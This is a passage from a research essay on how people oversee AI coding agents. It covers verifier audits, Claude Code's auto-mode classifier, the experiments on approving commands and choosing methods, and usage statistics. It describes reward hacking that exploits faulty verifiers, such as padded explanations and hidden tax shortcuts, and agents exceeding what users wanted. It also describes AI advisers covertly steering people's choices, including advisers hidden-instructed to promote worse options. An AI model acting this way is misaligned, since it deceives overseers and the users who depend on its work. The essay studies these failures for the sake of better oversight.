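| Audits of a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The acceptance figures alone were not enough to distinguish the disastrous result from the successful ones. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. Auditing a quarter did slightly better than auditing half, probably by chance. The cruder adjustment reached 98.4% with full auditing, so most of the benefit came from the audits, and the refinement mainly made progress faster.

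The conditions were unusually favourable, because the auditor was a program that knew the right answers and errors were common. At the start, 56% of accepted responses were wrong, so three random audits would have a 92% chance of finding at least one error. If only one accepted change in 200 contained the tax fault, 72 audits would have a 30% chance of including a change with the fault. The auditor would also have to recognise the fault, and a reviewer who had never heard of mid-month rate changes would mark the change correct.

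Choosing which attempts to audit first can reduce the number of labels needed. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) starts with groups in which few attempts pass. Under the simple training rule described earlier, a single pass among eight attempts gets a weight of 0.875, while each of seven passes gets 0.125, so an undetected cheat does more harm when few attempts pass. On programming problems, auditing in this order suppressed cheating with half the labels.

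The number of audits needed also depends on the defect. Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct verifier at every tenth training step mostly rescued models that would have levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The weakness remained, and the faulty verifier still accepted everything.

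### Seven faulty verifiers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tests which verifier defects matter, using a task where the truth of a model's explanations can be measured exactly. A list of rules decides whether to allow or block an agent's request, based on ten facts such as the user's role and whether the data is personal. The model must explain each decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which facts mattered in each one.

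Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model against seven verifiers, each with one defect. An exact checker also gave every attempt a true score, which did not affect training. The true score combines precision, the share of cited facts that mattered, with recall, the share of the necessary facts that the explanation cited. The model began at 0.731, and training against the exact checker instead raised its score to 0.871 on average.

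| Defect in the verifier | How often it prefers the worse of two explanations | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 45% | 0.714 |
| Checks that the cited facts suffice, ignores extra ones | 21% | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks recall, ignores precision | 19% | 0.692 |
| Misreads each fact at random, 5% of the time | 8% | 0.821 |
| The same, 15% of the time | 19% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
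| The same, 30% of the time | 35% | 0.641 |
| Treats similar facts as the same | 4% | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Works from rules with one missing | 7% | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Uses an AI judge to identify the cited facts | 9% | 0.865 |

Training with the two verifiers that ignored extra facts led the model to pad its explanations. In one example, the model cited eight facts, of which three mattered. Its recall was 1 and its precision was 3/8, so its true score was 2 × 0.375 / 1.375, or 0.55, but the faulty verifier gave it 1.00. The padded explanations weren't longer than the others, so a check on length would have missed the problem.

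Checking only the decision caused a different failure. The model already stated nearly every decision correctly, so all the attempts in a group usually got full marks. In 137 of 150 steps, no attempt scored above or below its group's average, so the model learned nothing.

The verifier with a missing rule scored good explanations far too low but did no clear harm, because it usually still ranked them correctly and this kind of training depends on comparisons within a group. The AI judge was harmless for the same reason. Treating similar facts as the same did little harm in one run and slightly more harm than predicted in the other.

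The 15% rate of random misreading here measures something different from the rate in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, so its effects look much worse. Here, each fact has a 15% chance of being misread, so with ten facts, about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰) contain at least one misreading.

Before training anything, people can measure how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. In these runs, the damage closely tracked that rate multiplied by the share of steps in which the model could learn something. When this product was the same, verifiers that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly. Measuring the rate in advance is useful, but it requires pairs of explanations whose quality somebody already knows.

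The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. On a second implementation, the verifier that checked only for sufficient facts did harm in all ten runs, and clearly in seven. But the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also tested the models on real access policies that the models had never seen. The model that had learned to pad had among the lowest precision on these policies. It also had the highest combined score, although the differences could be due to chance, so anyone choosing by that score alone might have picked the damaged model.

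### How much inspection upstream control needs

These results suggest that upstream control cannot wholly replace looking at outputs. Someone who never looks at them cannot discover a verifier's unforeseen faults before they do damage. Checking outputs to find such faults takes much less work than approving every output. The manager might compare a random sample of new invoices with the tax authority's published rates, and one wrong bill would be enough to correct the test for every later run. There is more reason to do this if the agent wrote the tests itself.

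Inspection has to continue throughout training because the model can discover new shortcuts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a large language model, describes regular audits for this reason. An AI grader also removed the reward from attempts with confirmed cheating, which stayed below 2% of the total. In *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, an audit of 4,352 attempts confirmed four cases of cheating, all on one flawed task. These low rates include only the cheating that the auditors could recognise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises auditors to look at more than the latest high-scoring outputs. Comparing outputs from different stages of training can show when a suspicious habit began.

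People need to do this work only where no better check exists. In most of the experiments, programs or stronger verifiers supplied the missing information. Debate and recursive reward modelling already include some inspection, but a judge's systematic mistakes are also blind spots, and more verdicts from the same judge would not reveal them.

The danger also depends on how the agent uses the verifier. Suppose 60% of an agent's attempts are sound, 10% contain the tax shortcut and 30% have other faults, and the test passes only the first two groups. If the agent retries until an attempt passes, one accepted program in seven contains the shortcut, and that share stays the same from one job to the next. Training on the test's scores can increase the share. Saving the accepted programs as examples for a later model can also increase it, a risk that *Occamy-1.0* points out.

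The controlled experiments used models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, mostly on artificial tasks with known answers. The proof that a verifier's own scores cannot guarantee that its errors will be detected applies to models of any size. But the rates of cheating, the damage and the number of audits required may differ for large agents doing ordinary work. A more capable model might find more shortcuts, or might understand the task well enough to avoid them. The experiments also do not show how well human auditors would do, because exact programs supplied the correct answers in the tests where audits worked best.

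## Experiments on people who approve and people who choose

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments on people supervising its coding agent, Claude Code. In the first, people approved or rejected the agent's commands. In the second, they chose how to measure whether a project had worked. People did badly at approving commands, which supports the case for upstream control. But they also let the agent make most of the choices about measurement, and upstream control relies on people to make such choices.

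### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the first trial. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They worked in an environment built for the study, where Claude Code asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

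Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, in which an automatic classifier reviews each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they blocked.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
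|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and auto mode together would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the tester adds almost nothing to auto mode. People are a poor backup here because testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. They might do better if they saw only a handful of doubtful commands instead of every routine one.

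Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline fits the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited. But fatigue cannot be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved about five in six even near the start.

The setting was artificial because the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose if it was damaged. A developer whose customer database is at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and in ordinary use people reject only 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 39% of its plans. Anthropic was also testing its own product, on the kind of command the product is built to block. It doesn't report how many of the trial's harmless commands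 auto mode would have blocked, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These limits make the size of the gap uncertain, but they seem unlikely to reverse it.

The trial also provides little evidence about whether the work is correct. Auto mode, like the limits in a signed mandate, would probably allow the tax shortcut, so the manager still needs a verifier for the bills.

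Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode would miss. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. This shows the benefit of upstream control, because one revision improved the review of every later action. However, Anthropic's own staff made that revision. Users can add their own rules, but by default they rely on limits the company chose.

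### A coin toss behind the agent's advice

If a classifier reviews the commands, people should have more time for the decisions that matter. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) introduces the second trial with the question of whether experts who work with agents actually make those decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report the full results in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026).

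In one experiment, 50 professional analysts with experience in causal inference (using data to work out what caused what) each used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. Some of the farms had signed up, and the board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or close it. The board wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity.

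The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could recommend anything. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences, which compares how enrolled farms and other farms changed over time | Levels adjustment, which compares the farms directly and corrects for known differences |
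| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All member farms |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | Close it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For every analyst and every choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not tamper with the data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

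On the four choices about method, the analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time, where 50% would mean that the agent had no influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues also express this as an effect of 72 percentage points. Let x be the probability that an analyst picks the first option when the agent favours it, and y the probability when the agent favours the second. The effect is x − y. Since the coin is fair, the average rate of agreement is

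(x + (1 − y)) / 2 = 1/2 + (x − y)/2

With x − y = 0.72, this gives 0.86. The 72-point difference is perhaps easier to interpret. If no analyst picked an option just because the agent opposed it, the coin flip determined 72% of the choices, and the analysts would have made the other 28% the same way whichever option the agent favoured.

The agent's preference had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation, at 17 points (p = 0.069). If the preference made no difference, chance would still produce an effect at least that large about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. The preference may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that 23-point effect is even less certain (p = 0.110).

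The agent could still influence the recommendation through the earlier choices. Its assigned preferences on those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the result is plausible because each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

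Researchers often register an analysis plan beforehand to show that they did not pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration weakens that assurance. It could hardly explain a 72-point effect, but it matters more for the results near the 5% significance threshold.

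Analysts who had already formed an opinion had only limited protection from the agent's influence. When it disagreed with them, they switched sides 60% of the time, 53 points more often than when it agreed. These figures probably rest on few cases, because the agent stated its preference first in 77% of the choices. In 39% of them, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) adds that experience, education and trust in AI had no reliable effect on how much the agent influenced people, although a group of 50 is too small to rule out moderate differences.

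### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else, and nobody guessed that the agent's preferences had been assigned.

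Experts misjudged what influenced them long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter recounts a study in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The altered prices influenced the estate agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly insisted they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

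This is a problem for any system that treats written reasons as evidence that a person made the decision. Suppose the invoicing manager signs a test plan and writes a sensible explanation of why 5,000 past invoices are the right test. The explanation could be the manager's own reasoning or the agent's argument in the manager's words, and both a reviewer and the manager may be unable to tell which.

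### Choosing a measure is choosing a verifier

The analysts' choices decided what the service had to do to pass. Suppose the advice leads a farm to spend 4% more and harvest 5% more from the same land. Yield per hectare rises by 5%, so the service clears the board's threshold. Yield per unit of cost rises by only about 1% (1.05/1.04 ≈ 1.0096), so the service fails on that measure, with no error in either calculation.

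The method of comparison matters for a similar reason. If careful farmers are the first to sign up, a direct comparison may count the results of their care as effects of the service, unless the analyst has data on how careful they are. Difference-in-differences removes any advantage that stays constant over time, but it assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the service. An agent that persuades the analyst to use one method or the other therefore helps decide what counts as success.

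The two experiments measured different kinds of failure.

| | Approving commands | Choosing how to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,053 paid testers | 50 professional analysts |
| Decisions | One dangerous command among many routine ones | Four choices about method and one recommendation |
| Right answer | Block the command | None, since both options are defensible |
| Result | Testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands | Analysts took the agent's side in 86% of the choices about method |
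| What an automatic check can do | Catch most of the dangerous commands | Show what each option implies, but not which one the cooperative should want |

Both figures are 86% by coincidence. Unlike the testers, the analysts made no mistakes, so a review of their finished analysis would find no error to correct. A long stream of prompts can't explain what the analysts did either, because they had about an hour and only a few choices to make. Upstream control saves people attention, but they don't necessarily use that attention to question the agent.

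Outside an experiment, nobody randomly assigns the agent's preference. KIberblick mentions another test in which an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams use that agent and defer to it this much, most of them will make the same choices and may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Human analysts agree much less. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a study in which more than 450 researchers reanalysed the data behind 100 published papers. Only 34% of the new results came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, and 74% supported the original conclusion. This variation is useful because readers can see from it that a result depends on analytical choices. If everyone used the same agent, the results would vary less but would depend just as much on those choices.

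### Whether the analysts gave up the decision

The second trial has a much more charitable interpretation. Both options were defensible, so nobody made a mistake by following the agent, and the agent argued honestly. A manager who changes a plan because an accountant gives a good reason has still made the decision. An analyst who repeated the agent's argument afterwards may have done so because they understood and accepted it. People asked to justify a choice also tend to give the reason for it, and may not think to mention who told them.

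A person who chooses without an agent is also subject to arbitrary influences. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a reanalysis of a project in which many teams studied whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The researchers' prior beliefs accounted for much of the difference between the teams' estimates. Two coding agents whose instructions included an anti-immigration belief produced almost the same average estimate as they did without it.

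The agent may also have improved the work. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. It also reports median times of 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. However, only 11 analysts worked without AI, so the percentages represent about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. Those 11 had also chosen to work without AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

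The choices affected the result, so the charitable reading is not enough. Even an analyst with no preference between two measures of productivity is working for a board that cares a great deal whether the service stays open. According to KIberblick, the agent also rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Many analysts may have been sincerely persuaded, but which option they found persuasive depended mostly on a coin toss. This fails the tracking condition for meaningful human control, which requires results to depend on the relevant people's reasons.

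Herdağdelen and colleagues do not establish whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. This matters because people who are persuaded need to hear the other side, while those who just go along need a reason to stop and think.

The defence also depends on the agent's honesty, which the person may not be able to judge. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option roughly five- to eightfold, yet between 76% and 87% of participants called them helpful. An analyst who found Claude Code's advice reasonable would therefore have had little protection if its instructions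 had been dishonest.

People don't always defer to AI. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish general practitioners estimated the risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis changed their estimates less than an equally informative rapid test did. One possible reason is that the doctors were judging a common, familiar illness, whereas the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. If so, a manager who knows billing well should be harder to sway about invoice tests than one who doesn't.

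Skill does not reliably protect people, though. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms. The six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated detection tool.

### Remedies for deference

Some of the analysts' choices were the cooperative's to make. The board had not said whether it cared more about harvests or about what they cost, so the simplest remedy is for the analyst to ask. An analyst who gets an answer doesn't need the agent's preference. Asking should work for the measure of productivity and for which farms to count. It would help less with the method of comparison, where the board would probably need the analyst's advice.

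For choices that remain with the analyst, KIberblick recommends writing down a preference before prompting the agent. Herdağdelen and colleagues similarly suggest that the agent could ask for the user's view first. The benefit may be modest, since analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. In the other 40% of cases, they may simply have been surer of their views. Even so, a written note would let a reviewer see that an analyst had changed their mind and ask why.

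Herdağdelen and colleagues also propose that agents present the best argument for each option. Their trial did not test this or the other remedies, because it varied only which options the agent favoured. Carro and colleagues' human debate experiment partly tested the idea. People's judgements improved after they heard two opposing advisers but not after they heard one. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment is also consistent with the proposal, because people relied on the AI too much when it showed its verdict as well as its evidence. Both experiments used questions with right answers. For a choice between two defensible methods, researchers would need a different measure of success, such as whether the agent's preference still predicts what people choose.

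Another remedy is to have the agent run every version of the analysis, so that the choice of method matters less. The four choices about method have two options each, so the agent could run all 16 combinations. If all 16 estimates are above 4%, the board can ignore the dispute about methods. If seven are above and nine below, the analyst can show the board which choices change the answer. Before signing an analysis, Turner similarly wants to be able to explain how its conclusions might change under alternatives. Turner would also write standing instructions requiring the agent to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might disagree. This remedy can still fail if the agent draws up the list of choices and leaves one out.

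Few teams have time to do all of this for every decision. KIberblick therefore relays the advice that organisations should choose which decisions need a person's own judgement and set aside time for them. In the invoicing case, the choice of test is an obvious candidate. Before opening Claude Code, the manager could spend twenty minutes listing the ways a bill can go wrong and then compare the list with the tests the agent proposes.

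An organisation cannot find out whether such measures work just by asking its staff, since the analysts' own accounts rarely mentioned the agent. With its staff's consent, it could repeat the coin-toss experiment. For choices where either option is acceptable, it would toss a coin to decide which one the agent prefers, apply the measures to half the staff, and compare how often each group chose the agent's preferred option.

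## Usage records from coding agents

Records of ordinary use cover far more people than experiments do, all doing their own work. However, the researchers don't choose the tasks or know in advance which commands are dangerous, whereas in an experiment they do. Most of the published records come from Anthropic, which sells the agent they describe.

### Rejected prompts and rejected plans

Claude Code asks users for permission to run single commands, and it can also write a plan for a task and wait for the user to accept it. According to Anthropic, users reject 3% of the permission prompts and 39% of the plans.

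This suggests that people exercise more judgement when they review a plan than when they respond to permission prompts. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, while a permission prompt often shows a line of code whose effect takes effort to work out, and the next prompt may follow within a minute.

The two rates don't prove it, though, because a rejection rate also depends on how many items deserve rejection. Let f be the share of items that need changing, h the share of those that users reject, and m the share of acceptable items that users reject anyway. Then

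rejection rate = fh + (1 − f)m

This example assumes m is zero. If 3% of commands need changing and users reject all of those, the rejection rate is 3%. If 60% of plans need changing and users reject 65% of those, the rejection rate is 39%. The rate is higher for plans even though users catch every faulty command and miss more than a third of the faulty plans. Real users are surely worse at checking commands, since paid testers approved most of the dangerous ones they saw. But there seems to be no comparable trial with faulty plans.

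A rejected plan may not contain a mistake either. The reader may realise that they asked for the wrong thing, or may want to add a detail. Upstream control needs that kind of judgement, but a count of rejections does not measure how many bad plans people accept. Prompts are also much more common than plans. At these rates, a session with 50 prompts and one plan would average 1.5 rejected commands and 0.39 rejected plans.

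The 3% excludes commands that no longer produce a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules allow any command, and many more allow a programming language such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks off. Many people had therefore stopped approving commands before Anthropic changed the default.

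dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier study in which experienced users approved fewer single steps but interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, where they watch the agent instead of approving each step. This differs from upstream control because they still judge the work while it happens. Trust may not be the whole reason for the shift. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that Claude Code asked about every action by default, so some of the shift may come from users adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

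### The automatic check and its rules

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode, the check that replaced most prompts, lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a separate model, which first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

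Anthropic wrote the fixed instructions this model uses to work out what an action does and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic also wrote the default policy, which has more than twenty rules about what to block. Users can edit the policy by listing the systems they trust, the actions to block and the exceptions to allow.

In the invoicing case, the tax shortcut would never reach the checking model, because it is an edit to a file inside the project. Anthropic lets such edits through because people can review them later in the project's version history.

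In an early test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user's request to clean up a set of changes did not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The mandate is again incomplete, but here a second model decides what it permits. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

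### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower under auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

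These rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose people run the same number of sessions in each mode, and ten sessions in each mode contain serious harm. If the systems flag all of those, plus 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto mode sessions, the rates are 10/159 (6.3%) and 10/417 (2.4%), even though the two modes are equally dangerous. This could happen if a blocked command makes a session look suspicious, because the systems would then flag more harmless sessions in auto mode.

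The users may also have differed, since people had to choose auto mode at the time. In manual sessions, a person may not have seen every command, because the user's own rules may have let the harmful one through. The tester trial avoids these problems because it gave people and auto mode the same commands. Together, the trial and the comparison make it unlikely that auto mode does worse than ordinary clicking, but the comparison is a poor guide to how much better auto mode does.

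### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is a larger study of decisions instead of prompts. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and credited each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

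This looks like upstream control in practice, since planning covers much of what goes into a mandate and a verifier. People also let the agent do more per message when they left the planning to it. Claude took about 16 actions per message when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

However, execution decisions can matter as much as planning decisions. Looking up the tax rate once per customer counts as execution because it is a choice about what code to write, but it changes what customers pay. The manager could make every planning decision in the session without learning about that choice.

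It is also hard to tell who made a planning decision. Suppose the manager asks how to test the new billing program, the agent suggests using 5,000 past invoices, and the manager replies, "Good, do that." If the classifier credits the manager, the 70% includes decisions in which people only agreed to the agent's suggestion. Of ten planning decisions, it might credit the user with seven even though the agent proposed three of those seven.

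The average does not show how often this happens. It may be common, because the 50 analysts usually heard the agent's preference before stating their own, and mostly adopted it. A transcript can also start too late to show where an idea came from, for instance if the manager arrives with a plan that another AI system drafted the day before. The opposite mistake is also possible, since an agent that appears to choose a testing method may be following an instruction that a person wrote months earlier.

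A company could improve its records by logging who first mentioned each option and whether the other party changed it. That would separate proposals from approvals, but it would not show whether the approver had considered the alternatives.

The classifier is difficult to check. Some of its labels matched automatic logs; for example, more than 90% of the sessions it labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. But these logs don't record who made a decision. Anthropic adds that many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the standard.

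### What domain knowledge adds

People who knew more about the task got more work from each instruction. Claude rated each user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A message from a typical novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words.

Part of that gap arises because experts use the agent for different work. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41) and 63% more output (1.13⁴ ≈ 1.63). Without those controls, the figures for experts are 2.4 times the actions and 5.3 times the output of novices.

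Experts also succeeded more often. In the table below, "verified success" means that a model judged the session successful and found hard evidence for it, such as passing tests or saved changes to the code.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success in sessions that hit trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
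| Gave up without writing code after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough. That knowledge doesn't have to include programming. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but specifies exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices the unusual month-end case it gets wrong. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. This is encouraging for upstream control, in which an invoicing manager needs to know about tax but doesn't need to read the code.

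Some of the link between expertise and success may come from the way Anthropic measured them. Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify, and passing tests counted towards verified success, so a user who asks for tests can score higher on both. When rating expertise, Claude also considered whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, which depends partly on how well the session went.

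More fundamentally, the study could not follow the code after the session ended. The faulty billing program would match all 5,000 invoices, the manager would save it, and the session would count as a verified success. The success rates therefore include an unknown number of errors that users accepted.

### Managing agents at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff use agents more heavily than most people do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains that the figure adds up the hours of agents running in parallel and assumes a 40-hour week for each person. An employee who kept six agents running throughout a 40-hour week would match the ratio, regardless of what the agents achieved.

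Reading everything their agents wrote would take non-technical employees half the working week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the figures by department.

| Department | Hours needed to read one person's agent output for a week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

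At the assumed speed of 250 words a minute, reading about 6.4 million words would take 424 hours, and a week has only 168. Much of that text is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but checking a difficult passage takes far longer than reading it. Engineers cannot carefully read every output before approving it.

*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for human input accounted for 80% of elapsed time in Claude sessions. The agents are also bad at showing which requests matter. One engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

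Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call *meta-work*, which includes writing reusable instructions, planning and reviewing work for other agents, and building tools to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%.

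These figures are shares of sessions, so they do not show how much working time shifted. A classifier produced them from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, which give little idea of how long anyone spent or how carefully they thought. Every session was a conversation with Claude, so employees who wrote instructions or planned reviews had an agent's help, and the records do not show whether the employee or the agent made the choices. Some employees also have one agent review another's work, so agents do part of the checking.

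Anthropic's staff had a few hundred standing instructions for their agents in July 2025 and 8,500 by July 2026, according to the report, as quoted in Illingworth's *Anthropic Wrote 8,500 Rules for Its AI* (2026). The number of instructions grew much faster than the company, which tripled in size over the last year (Token Runner, *The Missing Junior*, 2026). Illingworth points out that Anthropic published the number but none of the text, so outsiders cannot tell how many instructions set serious limits and how many concern matters such as formatting. Somebody also has to keep the instructions current. At the 5% stale rate in Gholinejad's example, agents would be working from 425 outdated instructions.

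Some evidence suggests that code quality has not fallen. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote with code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and part of the project. Engineers removed or reversed both at about the same rate. But commits per engineer had grown to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. If the rate of reversals stayed constant, engineers were undoing about five times as much work as before. They also reverse only the faults they notice, and the tax shortcut could go unnoticed for months.

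Tech Times' *Claude Code Skills* (2026) describes a post by Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar, who reported that written instructions for verifying work had improved quality more than any other type of instruction and could be worth a week's work. This supports putting effort into verifiers, though it is a practitioner's judgement and not a controlled comparison.

### Records from other companies

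The few comparable figures from outside Anthropic come from customers that Anthropic chose to feature. At Gusto, a payroll company, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that rate. A typical session in the 400,000-session study had about four exchanges of ten actions each. If auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and the false alarms are independent, about 15% of sessions with 40 harmless actions would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996⁴⁰ ≈ 0.15).

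Adobe and Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, run agents in auto mode and have engineers review the finished changes. The engineers no longer approve each command, but they still approve outputs, in larger pieces. They have the same problem as the manager who has several thousand changed lines to review, unless the agents produce little enough to read.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. Unlike usage logs, interviews can show why a company changed its procedures.

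## Field studies and cases of who really sets the goals and tests

Usage logs record what people and agents did, but they seldom show how anyone chose a goal or a test. An observer can learn more by being there when people argue about those choices. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists build benchmark tasks for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The team wants to know whether an agent can do ordinary lab work in a way scientists would accept.

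Passi and Singh divide supervision into steering before a run, monitoring during it and auditing after it. Steering is close to upstream control because people use it to set the task, limits and permissions, and to give the agent guidance.

### One fly for the whole group

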